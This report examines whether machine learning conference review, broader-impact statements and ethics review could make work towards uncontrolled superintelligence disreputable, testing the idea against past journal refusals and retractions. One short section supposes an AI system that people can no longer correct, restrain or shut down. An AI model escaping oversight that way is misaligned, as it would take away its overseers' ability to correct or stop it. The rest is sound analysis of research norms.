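# Conference ethics review and broader-impact requirements as channels for professional norms in machine learning

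## How machine learning research is published and reviewed

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. It produced the language models and other systems that most people now call artificial intelligence. Its researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, which select papers by peer review. Other researchers read each paper and advise on whether to accept it. Since 2020 the main conferences have also asked authors to consider the harm their work could do, and have sent some papers to ethics reviewers. A more ambitious idea is that conferences and reviewers could make some kinds of research disreputable, above all work towards AI that nobody could control. Whether they could depends first on what a conference decides, who decides it, and what a researcher could lose as a result.

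### Conferences rather than journals

Computer scientists mostly publish through conferences. They submit complete papers, reviewers judge the full text, and the accepted paper is the final publication. In biology or physics, a conference talk usually reports work in progress, and the journal article that follows is the publication that counts. A "venue" is any conference or journal that selects papers by peer review.

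The usual explanation for this habit is speed. A conference has a fixed date, so its organisers must decide on papers by then, while a journal can ask for one revision after another. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set deadlines of May 6 for full papers and September 24 for decisions. The conference opens on December 6, according to the October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026), seven months after the submission deadline, which is quick by the standards of academic publishing.

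Machine learning has journals, some of them highly regarded, but their authors still want the conference audience. NeurIPS (2026) listed 88 papers in its announcement of this year's journal track. Three journals had already accepted these papers, and their authors will also present them at the conference. The organisers gave visibility as the reason.

Five conferences come up most often:

- NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, covers the whole of machine learning and meets in December.
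- ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has a similarly broad scope and meets in summer.
- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, grew up around neural networks and meets in spring.
- ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is the leading conference on language processing.
- CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, is the leading conference on images and video.

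### From submission to decision

Conferences differ in the details of their procedures, but NeurIPS is fairly representative. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook describes how a paper moves through this year's cycle.

Authors upload a single file with at most nine pages of main text, followed by references, any appendices and the paper checklist. Every author team must answer the checklist's questions on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact. Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities, so authors remove their names and anything else that could identify them. A paper that is too long or reveals its authors risks desk rejection, which is refusal for breaking a rule rather than on scientific merit and usually comes before review.

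The anonymity has a large gap, because authors may post the same work under their own names as a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from searching for the preprint of a paper they are reviewing, but a reviewer who finds it by accident may still review the paper.

The organisers then match papers to technical reviewers, who judge scientific merit. Reviewers bid for the papers they feel able to assess, and the organisers screen out conflicts of interest such as a shared employer or a recent joint paper. Many reviewers have also submitted papers to the same conference. A submission typically receives three to five scores, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), a contribution to a debate about an experiment on review at ICML. NeurIPS (2026) gave this year's reviewers four weeks, from May 29 to June 25, in the timetable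 for its evaluations and datasets track. The same timetable applies to the main track.

On the review form, reviewers score a paper out of four for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They can also flag an ethical concern. Ethics reviewers may then be asked to comment on the paper, but they cannot reject it.

An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, oversees a batch of papers. Area chairs chase late reviews, replace missing reviewers and write a meta-review, which weighs the individual reviews and recommends a decision. In 2026 they had to write a first version of the meta-review before the authors replied, so that the authors knew which objections mattered. The authors could then answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and report new results, but they could not revise the paper. Authors, reviewers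 and the area chair then discussed the paper, and a second discussion followed that the authors could not see.

The area chair then agrees on a recommendation with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs. The program chairs, the researchers who run the selection, make the final decision. An area chair may overrule reviewers who all agree, but under the handbook is expected to write a justification as thorough as a full review, and such cases are rare. The reviewers' advice is therefore not binding, but it normally prevails. Program chairs can write a policy to promote norms through review, but thousands of volunteers apply it, each to a few papers and mostly without seeing how the others do so.

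Some conferences have begun to use AI in peer review. The journalist 张岂萍 (2026) reported in *高分拒，低分录？* that each paper in the 2027 cycle of AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, first received two human reviews and one separately labelled AI review. The AI review included no score or recommendation. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which reviewers could use an approved language model on some of their assigned papers and no language model on the others.

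### How much of the process is public

ICLR is the only one of the three general conferences that releases all submissions and reviews after decisions, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens to papers that reviewers flag on ethical grounds. NeurIPS and ICML release a rejected paper only when its authors opt in. For accepted papers, NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the meta-reviews and the discussion with the authors, but keeps the reviewers and chairs anonymous.

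Nishi and colleagues needed rejected papers to study, so they used only ICLR, where they could collect 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Access to rejected papers also affects the profession. If NeurIPS rejects a paper because of the harm it might do, outsiders will usually never hear of it, since the authors have little reason to publish the refusal, and colleagues can hardly learn from it. At ICLR, they can read the objection, though not the name of the person who made it.

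### Scale and selectivity

The conferences are now very large, as the table's recent figures for four of them show. The NeurIPS figures come from its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and the ICLR figures come from a similar retrospective by ICLR (2026). The ICML figures come from a notice by RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre (2026). The AAAI figures cover only the main track and come from a third-party tracker cited by 张岂萍.

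| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | 6,352 | 26.6% |
| AAAI 2027 | 42,024 | 5,545 | 13.2% |

The ICLR acceptance rate makes the judging look harsher than it was, because it includes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew before a decision and 779 that the organisers desk-rejected. Of the 13,763 papers that remained for a decision, 39% were accepted.

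Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024 at five leading conferences: AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The tenfold rise is slightly overstated because IJCAI did not meet in 2014. Submissions have kept climbing since 2024. NeurIPS received 9,122 in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, the latter up 42% from the year before, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*.

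NeurIPS 2025 listed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), with about 13 submissions for every area chair. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 takes 184,000 hours of expert work, assuming two hours for a proper review, which is a working figure rather than a measured one. Even as an assumption, two hours suggests how little time a reviewer has for a paper's technical content, let alone its consequences.

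The results are also noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS organisers gave a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. This is better than chance, since two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would agree on only about a quarter of their choices. But the outcome for a borderline paper depends heavily on which reviewers it gets. *Position* (2026), an essay that proposes a system of credits for reviewers, argues that many papers leaning towards acceptance may also be rejected purely for lack of capacity.

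Rejection carries little shame in machine learning because it happens to about three in four papers, including good ones, and authors usually resubmit elsewhere. A conference that wanted a rejection to count as a reprimand would have to make clear that it was different from an ordinary rejection.

### What acceptance is worth

A paper at one of these conferences is a credential. University hiring committees and company recruiters take it as a sign that independent experts have checked a candidate's work, and advertisements for research posts often name the conferences. Many doctoral theses consist largely of conference papers, and some departments expect students to have at least one before graduating. Promotion committees also count them. Conference papers can also help researchers apply for a US O-1A visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability, because its rules accept scholarly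 articles as evidence, as well as judging the work of others, which includes peer review.

ICLR has recently made past acceptance more directly valuable. For its 2027 conference, authors who have never published at a major venue may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this rule. In their model, the newest authors made up about 29% of the pool but led 76% of the papers that the rule blocked. Authors with a past acceptance were only about a tenth of a standard deviation abler than the rest, because their credential came from the same noisy reviews. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they fit the committee experiments in suggesting that acceptance reveals rather little about ability, even though it can matter a great deal to a career.

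Some people cheat in peer review. The NeurIPS handbook reports that a small number of reviewers in past years bid deceptively for papers to review, and it bans authors and reviewers from secretly cooperating. AAAI had a dispute over the same practice in 2026.

Any leverage conferences have over researchers comes from the value of an accepted paper to a researcher's career. This leverage is greatest over students and others who still need to find a job, and presumably smaller over researchers who already have well-paid jobs at companies that do not need the paper published.

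### General capability and loss of control

Most papers at these conferences have nothing to do with catastrophe, and the argument about superintelligence applies to only some of them. A few terms help identify the papers it applies to.

In machine learning, a model is the program that results from feeding data to a learning method. General capability is a model's ability across many tasks, as opposed to one application. For example, a training method that makes a language model better at mathematics, programming and planning at once raises general capability, whereas a system that finds tumours in X-rays is an application. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are those that train the most capable models.

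Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Uncontrolled superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, built without a reliable way to control it. Hardly anyone would submit a paper whose stated aim was to build such a system. Work that leads to one would more likely look like ordinary research on general capability, such as a more efficient training method or a better planning method, and its authors might not intend that result.

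### Rules, professional norms and stigma

Conferences can influence conduct in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

A rule is written down, and an organisation enforces it. In 2026, for example, some ICML reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use language models, and the organisers hid watermarks in the papers to catch those who used them anyway. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers as a result. The rule worked because the organisers could detect breaches and had something the offenders wanted.

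A professional norm is a shared expectation about conduct that colleagues uphold through approval and disapproval, without needing a written rule or an official enforcer. Releasing code with a paper is probably an example. Coakley and colleagues found that 13% of empirical papers at the five conferences they studied made code available in 2014 and 69% in 2024. The share was already rising by about four percentage points a year before 2019, when NeurIPS became the first of the five to introduce a reproducibility checklist. Researchers' expectations seem to have changed before the formal requirement existed, although sharing code may simply have become easier.

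Stigma falls on the person, not just the paper. An author who keeps code private may annoy a reviewer and get a slightly lower score, but nobody thinks less of the author's other work. An author who invents data loses the trust of colleagues, who may stop collaborating and start to doubt everything that author has published. Rules can add to stigma by informing others of the misconduct. NeurIPS's penalties for plagiarism include rejecting all the offender's papers under consideration and notifying the offender's home institution and other conferences. The notice harms the offender because academics already despise plagiarism, and it would do far less harm if they saw nothing wrong with it.

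## The argument that publication venues could make a line of research disreputable

In March 2018 the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger computer scientists within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), proposed on its blog that peer reviewers make authors face the harm their work could do. The proposal's first author, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, chaired the group. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) later posted it as a preprint, *It's Time to Do Something*. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that NeurIPS pointed its authors to the proposal when it began to require broader impact statements in 2020.

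Partridge and Allman (2015), in *Addressing Ethical Considerations in Network Measurement Papers*, had already explored requiring an ethics section in papers that measure computer networks. Hecht and his co-authors wanted something similar for all of computing.

### What Hecht and colleagues asked of reviewers

Hecht and his colleagues complained that computer scientists described the benefits of their work in papers, grant proposals and press releases but left out the harms. They compared this to a medical literature that reported the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. Hecht warned that the field risked becoming like the oil and tobacco industries (Gibney, 2018, *The ethics of computer science*).

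The group's remedy was for reviewers to require authors to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative" and to support their claims with citations. As a first test of what was reasonable, it suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. Where their field allowed it, reviewers could apply the standard to the next paper they received, without waiting for conference organisers to act.

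The group gave rejection a narrow role. In one of its examples, researchers predict illness from people's social media posts and don't mention privacy in their paper. Reviewers would reject the paper for misrepresenting its impacts. If the researchers discussed the harms properly, the conference could accept it, even if everyone involved agreed that the work would do more harm than good. The group was harsher on grant proposals because it thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them.

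Hecht and colleagues wanted the profession to judge researchers on their choice of projects. They thought someone who repeatedly chose antisocial research should find it hard to get a job, tenure or promotion, as a plagiarist does. This is close to stigma, since peers would judge the researcher on evidence from the venue. Hecht told Quartz, a news site, in 2020 that publications matter so much to careers that new standards for papers could change the direction of research. He thought having to state the harms of their work "over and over again" would affect researchers' decisions.

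The group expected the objection that nobody can foresee how others will use a technology. It replied that authors already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, and that some harms, such as job losses from driverless vehicles, had been obvious for years. This reply is weaker for superintelligence. Loss of control would probably pass the media coverage test today, but the coverage is about AI in general and does little to help a reviewer decide whether a particular training method adds to the danger.

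### Disclosure, reflection, refusal and disapproval

A venue can influence norms by making authors disclose possible harms, making them reflect on those harms, rejecting their papers, or publicly expressing disapproval. The 2018 proposal combines several of these, but a venue can do any one of them without the others.

Researchers can disclose risks without reflecting much on them. A British research funder once required nanoscientists applying for grants to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that very few mentioned environmental effects, none mentioned future effects on society, and most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they had felt they lacked the expertise for the task. The few who went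 further had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

Reflection can also happen without public disclosure. Several ACM conferences on computer networks require authors who study users to get approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people before it begins. In their application, the authors must assess the risks to participants and propose ways to reduce them, but readers of the paper do not normally see it.

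The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) announced in 2020 that it would begin rejecting papers on ethical grounds. A conference can do this confidentially, without publicly criticizing the paper.

The reverse happened in 2015 at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. A paper submitted there described Encore, a tool that had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the programme committee accepted the paper but printed a statement of its ethical concerns at the top. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, the committee objected that users might face reprisals under regimes without due process and that most would be unlikely to consent.

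Refusal and disapproval can also reinforce each other. *The origin, development, and regulation of norms*, by the legal scholar McAdams, discusses the idea that a law strengthens a norm by what it states, apart from any punishment. A published rule against some kind of research might strengthen disapproval of that research in the same way, even if each refusal under the rule stayed secret.

### The argument in six premises

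Hecht and his co-authors were thinking of privacy, faked videos and lost jobs. If their reasoning is extended to uncontrolled superintelligence, it becomes an argument with six premises:

- **Scope:** a venue's rules can name the work in question.
- **Recognition:** reviewers can tell such work when they see it.
- **Agreement:** enough reviewers and organisers share the judgement that it is wrong.
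- **Effect:** refusal changes what researchers do, as well as how they write it up.
- **No bypass:** no other route gives a researcher equal standing.
- **Reach:** the people who would build the system need the venue.

The argument assumes that the research can be defined clearly enough to single out. The best evidence for this would be a definition that led independent readers to pick out the same papers. The premise would fail if every definition either covered most of machine learning or exempted anyone who avoided the word "superintelligence". In *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), a study of how norms spread among states, Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms work better than ambiguous and complex ones. AI research may be hard to define that clearly. When the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow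 down AGI* (2023) that stigma could deprive the field of talent and money, a commenter replied that "doing AI" is a much vaguer category than using human stem cells.

Even with a clear rule, reviewers would have to recognize the papers it covers, including those that state no such aim. It would support the premise if reviewers working separately flagged the same papers, especially if the flagged work later proved important to building more dangerous systems. Institutional review boards have a much better defined task, protecting study participants, yet Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies in which their decisions varied widely. Finnemore and Sikkink cite a finding that norms against bodily harm spread best when a short causal chain links the act to the injury. The chain from a more efficient training method to a loss of control is long, and parts of it are conjecture.

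**Agreement.** A survey in which most reviewers condemned work towards uncontrolled superintelligence would supply only half of the evidence needed, because people tend to follow a norm when they believe that others follow it and approve of it, on an account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). Those beliefs can be badly wrong. In one study, every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords were. Researchers who privately disapprove of a project may likewise keep quiet because they think they are alone. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call to prohibit its development, addressed this problem directly. Its organisers said they aimed to create "common knowledge" of expert opposition. An open split among reviewers would be evidence against the premise. Prunkl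 and colleagues conclude from the SIGCOMM dispute that a research community's ethical oversight can suffer when its norms are unsettled.

It is unclear how many researchers would be enough. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reached a tipping point, after which it spread quickly, before about a third of states had adopted it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty states, in 1930, and then spread to about 48 more in two decades. This threshold may not apply to researchers, and the study offers no theory of why tipping points occur or how to predict them. Many norms never reach one. For example, some of the people who campaigned successfully against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign failed.

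Authors submit a paper after doing the research, so a refusal can influence only later projects. Evidence for that influence would be researchers dropping or redirecting projects because they expected a refusal, or students choosing other topics. Evidence against it would be the same methods reappearing under a different description or at the next conference, which is easy in a field where authors resubmit routinely. Stigma might work better than refusal, and Miller thinks AI researchers are vulnerable to it because they are used to prestige and could easily find other well-paid work. But Miller also observes that researchers in long-stigmatised fields, such as behaviour genetics, have learned to tolerate criticism, so stigma may leave the work to the people who care least about others' opinion.

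The argument assumes that researchers can't bypass the venues. One test is to compare researchers who do similar work but reach their audiences by different routes. The venues would have power over researchers if those without conference papers fared worse in hiring, however much attention their preprints received, but not if a widely read preprint or company report earned the same jobs and respect. In 2018, Hecht and colleagues recognized that preprints reach an audience without peer review, and asked technology journalists to question researchers about harms as a reviewer would. Some of the group wanted the press to stop covering preprints altogether.

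The argument assumes that publication venues can influence the companies best able to build superintelligence. In 2020, the linguist Emily Bender told Quartz that there was "just about no buffer" between conferences and real life, partly because much of the work presented came from industry laboratories. Continued publication by those companies would support the premise, as would evidence that their staff would leave if they could not publish. It would fail if the companies could recruit and make progress in secret. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. In the campaign against land mines, the support of France and Britain mattered because both produced mines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not critical. A condemnation signed by thousands of academics who will never train a frontier model could resemble a mine ban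 signed by countries without mines. The mine ban spread without the United States, and each country that gives up mines reduces the harm. But with uncontrolled superintelligence, one company that refused to stop might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

### What refusal needs and disapproval can do without

A rule for refusing papers depends on all six premises. Organisers must write it, reviewers must be able to apply it to individual papers, and enough reviewers must be willing to enforce it. Refusal must then deny authors something they value and cannot get elsewhere, and those authors must include the people who would build the system. If the premises hold only partly, the rule might still discourage some work, but partial failures at every step would together leave it with little effect.

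Public disapproval can work even if a venue cannot identify the relevant papers or stop them from appearing elsewhere. An organisation does not have to sort tens of thousands of submissions to condemn the aim of building a superintelligence that nobody can control, and people can think less of such work wherever it appears. The scope can also be looser, because a vague condemnation does not deprive an innocent author of a publication. These advantages shrink if the venue attaches its disapproval to particular papers, as SIGCOMM did, because someone must then choose the papers.

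Disapproval needs agreement even more than refusal does, because a few program chairs could impose a rule for a year but cannot make their colleagues think badly of someone. The builders need not want a conference paper for disapproval to affect them, but they must care what other researchers think of them or depend on recruits who do. McAdams gives some reason to take this motive seriously, arguing that norms begin with the desire for esteem, which others can sometimes withhold without giving anything up. Each person's loss of esteem is often tiny, but it can grow into a powerful norm as people compete for respect or try to avoid looking deviant.

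### Whether venues should judge desirability at all

Some researchers would reject the argument even if all its premises were true. They think a venue should judge whether a result is true, new and important to the field, and let society decide whether it is welcome. This view reflects a broader principle that philosophers call the value-free ideal, which holds that social, ethical and political values should have a limited place in scientific work. Nanayakkara and colleagues, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, say that scientific thinking has tended towards this ideal since the 1960s.

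The objection is serious in practice. Computer scientists are trained to check experiments and proofs, not to forecast social consequences. If venues suppressed sound but unwelcome results, readers could no longer trust the literature to reflect what researchers had found. A majority could also suppress unpopular work that deserved consideration. Miller thinks stigma could slow AI, but he also believes it crushed promising fields such as intelligence research.

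The usual reply is that venues already reject some true work. Many would turn down an experiment on people who never consented, even if its findings were accurate. The 2025 reviewer guide of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, lists unethically collected datasets among the concerns for reviewers to consider, along with warfare and harm from later uses of the work. Hecht and colleagues add that papers are already full of claims about social benefit, so reviewers who let these claims pass are hardly neutral.

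The reply shows that venues do not judge only truth, but it does not justify every new ground for refusal. Most of the accepted grounds concern how researchers treated people or obtained data. Refusing papers to discourage work on superintelligence would depend on what others might later build with the results, which is far harder to establish. Past refusals based on possible misuse are therefore a closer precedent than the rules on consent. The point about claimed benefits supports requiring authors to disclose harms more than it supports rejecting their papers.

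A venue that publishes a paper but publicly disapproves of it avoids much of the difficulty, because others can still check the result. The venue is nonetheless taking a moral position, and a researcher who holds strictly to the value-free ideal would object to that too.

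## Cases where journals and conferences refused a kind of work

Journals and conferences have refused several kinds of work, some of them long enough ago that we can see what happened next. A plausible hypothesis is that refusal works best when the offence is visible in the paper itself, few researchers defend it, and the authors have nowhere equally good to publish. This section tests it against two cases from computing and three from the life sciences. Many of these refusals were retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper it has already published.

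### The Lena test image

Researchers who compress or sharpen digital images compare their methods on standard pictures. The best known is Lena, a crop from a 1972 Playboy centrefold of the Swedish model Lena Forsén. Engineers at the University of Southern California, tired of their usual test images, scanned it in 1973 after somebody happened to walk in with the magazine. Its mixture of detail, flat areas, shading and texture made it useful. David Munson, who edited a leading image-processing journal, admitted in 1996 that a mostly male field had also liked it because the woman was attractive. In 1999 the mathematician Dianne O'Leary objected that lecturers who used such pictures were catering only to men.

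Publishers were slow to act. In 2018, Nature Nanotechnology stopped considering papers that used the Lena image, and SPIE, which publishes optics journals, began asking for a convincing scientific reason to use it. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, posted its *New Guidelines for Using the “Lena Image”* (2024) for editors in February 2024. IEEE barred the image from new manuscripts from 1 April, according to 404 Media's *Scientific Journal Bans Images of ‘Lena,’ Researchers’ Favorite Centerfold*.

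Editors can enforce this rule by looking at the figures. Authors can comply by running their method on another picture, and the Journal of Modern Optics had suggested three in 2017. SPIE thought the science would lose nothing, since a small scan from the 1970s is a poor test of modern methods. The ban therefore did not require anyone to give up a project. A ban on methods that raise general capability would burden authors far more, because the method is usually the paper's main result. IEEE also acted 25 years after O'Leary's complaint, when other publishers had already moved, so its ban seems to have confirmed a norm more than it created one.

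### Withdrawn image datasets

Some image collections used to train computer vision systems show people who never agreed to take part. One of them, DukeMTMC, came from eight surveillance cameras that filmed people on the Duke University campus in 2014. Researchers in the United States, Europe and China could obtain it freely. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers build and use datasets, it went offline on 2 June 2019, after the Financial Times and the researchers Harvey and LaPlace had drawn attention to it. The creators of another collection, Tiny Images, withdrew it after an audit found offensive labels.

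Dataset creators withdrew DukeMTMC, Tiny Images and MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, but conferences went on accepting papers that used the data. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recounts a study of all three by Peng and colleagues, which found that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M remained widely available on file-sharing sites and in derived versions. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that, months after the withdrawals, researchers had used the datasets hundreds of times in published papers.

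A reviewer can easily spot the dataset name DukeMTMC in a paper if they know its creators withdrew it. Datasets derived from withdrawn ones are harder to spot. During the pandemic, for example, some researchers added masks to the faces in withdrawn datasets to improve facial recognition. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) points out that derived datasets can also lose the warnings that came with the originals.

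Use of a withdrawn dataset may fade with time. An earlier study found 21 projects on GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022. But its search relied on Google and the dataset's name, so it could have missed many projects, and it did not cover private code.

NeurIPS has since made it a rule, in its code of ethics, that authors should not use datasets their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. The code refers authors to a list of deprecated datasets, which researchers should no longer use, so reviewers do not need to know each dataset's history. The list probably helps most with the original datasets, and it is unclear how far it has reduced their use.

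Some critics of these datasets doubt that withdrawing them is the right remedy. *Multimodal datasets* argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems. Large institutions hold similar datasets that outsiders cannot inspect, and the paper predicts that those will do serious harm too. A refusal that applies only to open research might not affect this hidden work.

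### Transplants from executed prisoners

For years, Chinese hospitals transplanted organs from executed prisoners, which national policy allowed. International standards forbid this because condemned prisoners cannot consent freely. Some journals had a rule against research on such transplants long before they enforced it widely. Caplan, Rockman and Turka announced in the Journal of Clinical Investigation that the journal would no longer consider papers on human transplants unless the authors could show that the donor had freely consented.

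Rogers, Robertson and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources*, checked how well published studies had followed these standards. They searched three databases for English-language papers from January 2000 to April 2017 on recipients of hearts, livers or lungs in mainland China, and found 445 studies covering 85,477 transplants. Of these studies, 92.5% did not state whether any organs came from executed prisoners, and 99% did not report that the donors had consented. Nineteen papers stated that no organs came from prisoners but included 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme. The researchers called on journals to retract all of this literature pending an investigation of each paper.

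Reviewers could have noticed these omissions from the manuscripts alone. One reason they didn't may be that 73% of the papers reported approval from an ethics committee, which could reassure reviewers without establishing anything about the donors. A 2012 paper in Molecular Oncology, for instance, reported approval from two hospitals and consent from its patients but not where the livers came from. The journal retracted it in August 2026, and its *RETRACTION* (2026) also cites duplicated data.

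Retractions have been slow. By October 2025, journals had retracted only 44 of the 445 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). At least 17 others still carried expressions of concern issued in 2019 or 2020, which warn readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Rogers and her colleagues had not followed up with the journals after publishing their review. Rogers suspects that the rise in retractions in 2025 followed emails from Simone Francis, a volunteer with a campaign group, who wrote to all 173 journals named in the review. Elsevier, which publishes some of these journals, left each editor to decide separately.

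Once editors did investigate, they often put the burden of proof on the authors, so they did not have to find out what had happened in a Chinese hospital years earlier. In 2019 one research team told PLOS ONE that most of the organs at their hospital had come from executed prisoners (*Retraction*, 2019). Such admissions are unusual, and many authors never reply. Transplant International's *Retraction* (2026) withdrew a 2015 paper because neither the authors nor their institution would say who the donors were. In August 2026 the journal Medicine retracted papers by Shen, Li and colleagues and by Wang, Yang and colleagues because it lacked sufficient evidence that the studies had not used prisoners' organs.

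The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) adopted a simpler rule. *International society for heart and lung transplantation statement on transplant ethics* (Holm, Fedson and colleagues, 2022) set out the society's decision to refuse all transplant research that used human donors in China for its meetings, registry and journals. Reviewers needed to know only the donors' country, but the rule also excluded work by any Chinese surgeons whose donors had consented. In July 2026 ISHLT adopted a new ethics statement that deliberately avoids case-specific rules. Under the accompanying framework, the society must decide whether it has "sufficient confidence" in a submission to present it under its own name (ISHLT, 2026). This is more flexible but requires the kind of judgement that the 2022 rule avoided.

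It is hard to tell whether any of this changed how hospitals obtain organs. China announced that it would stop using prisoners' organs from 1 January 2015, as an *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2026) in the Journal of Diabetes Investigation notes, but Holm and colleagues maintained in 2022 that the state still supported the practice. Most retractions came years after the announcement, so they cannot have caused it. The clearest change is in what authors write. *Preoperative CT-derived skeletal muscle phenotypes, postoperative complication burden, and long-term survival*, a 2026 study from a Chinese military hospital, includes a detailed account of how donors' families agree to donation and who reviews the process, which the earlier papers lacked. Readers still have to trust the hospital's account, since its own staff coordinated the procurement of the organs.

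### DNA from Chinese minorities

Forensic geneticists study how DNA varies between populations, partly to help police identify people. Yves Moreau, a computational biologist at the University of Leuven, has campaigned since about 2019 against papers that used DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. He argues that people in these groups cannot freely refuse to give DNA when the police are involved. By 2020 he had counted more than 100 papers on such minorities with at least one co-author from the Chinese police, according to Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020).

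The offence is much harder to see here than in the transplant papers, because many of these papers reported consent. One 2019 paper in Human Genetics stated that its participants had volunteered and consented in writing, and that the ethics committee of China's Institute of Forensic Science had approved the study. For Better Science (2021), a blog on research misconduct, asked what reason any reviewer would have had to suspect coercion. One clue was the author list, which included Li Caixia, the chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Two scientific journals retract articles involving Chinese DNA research* reports that Human Genetics retracted the paper in 2021 and that a second journal retracted another paper Li had co-written. The New York Times had examined both studies in 2019.

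Other cases also needed an investigation. The corresponding author of one paper admitted to the publisher that the ethics statement was false and that the institution's committee had never approved the study. In December 2021, Human Genetics retracted a paper that used DNA from nearly 38,000 men, after a long effort by Moreau, according to The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* (2021). Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine retracted a group of papers in early 2024, nearly three years after Moreau first wrote to its editor.

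Editors disagreed about how broadly to refuse papers. One publisher saw no merit in boycotting an entire country and wanted to judge each paper separately, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. Several scientists on the board of a large American publisher resigned over the issue. Judging papers individually is fairer to honest authors than ISHLT's 2022 rule, but it takes far longer.

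Moreau's work has led to 30 retractions since 2019, and 96 articles have come under suspicion, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*. Journals have retracted between a quarter and a third of these papers, depending on whether the two counts overlap. That is a higher share than the tenth of transplant papers retracted by 2025, but the comparison is rough because Moreau picked out suspicious papers, whereas Rogers and her colleagues included every study that met their search criteria.

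The research continued after the retractions began. In 2022, three years later, PLoS ONE published a study of blood samples from hundreds of people in Tibet, which its authors recommended for forensic identification. *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (Lewis, 2024) describes how the study caught Moreau's attention. Police can also build a DNA database without publishing anything.

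### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people but has killed a large share of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted a paper to Science and Kawaoka submitted one to Nature.

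In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, because it feared that someone could use those details to start a pandemic. The board had no power to stop publication, but the journals held the papers back while officials looked, unsuccessfully, for a workable way to give the missing details to researchers with a good reason to see them. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

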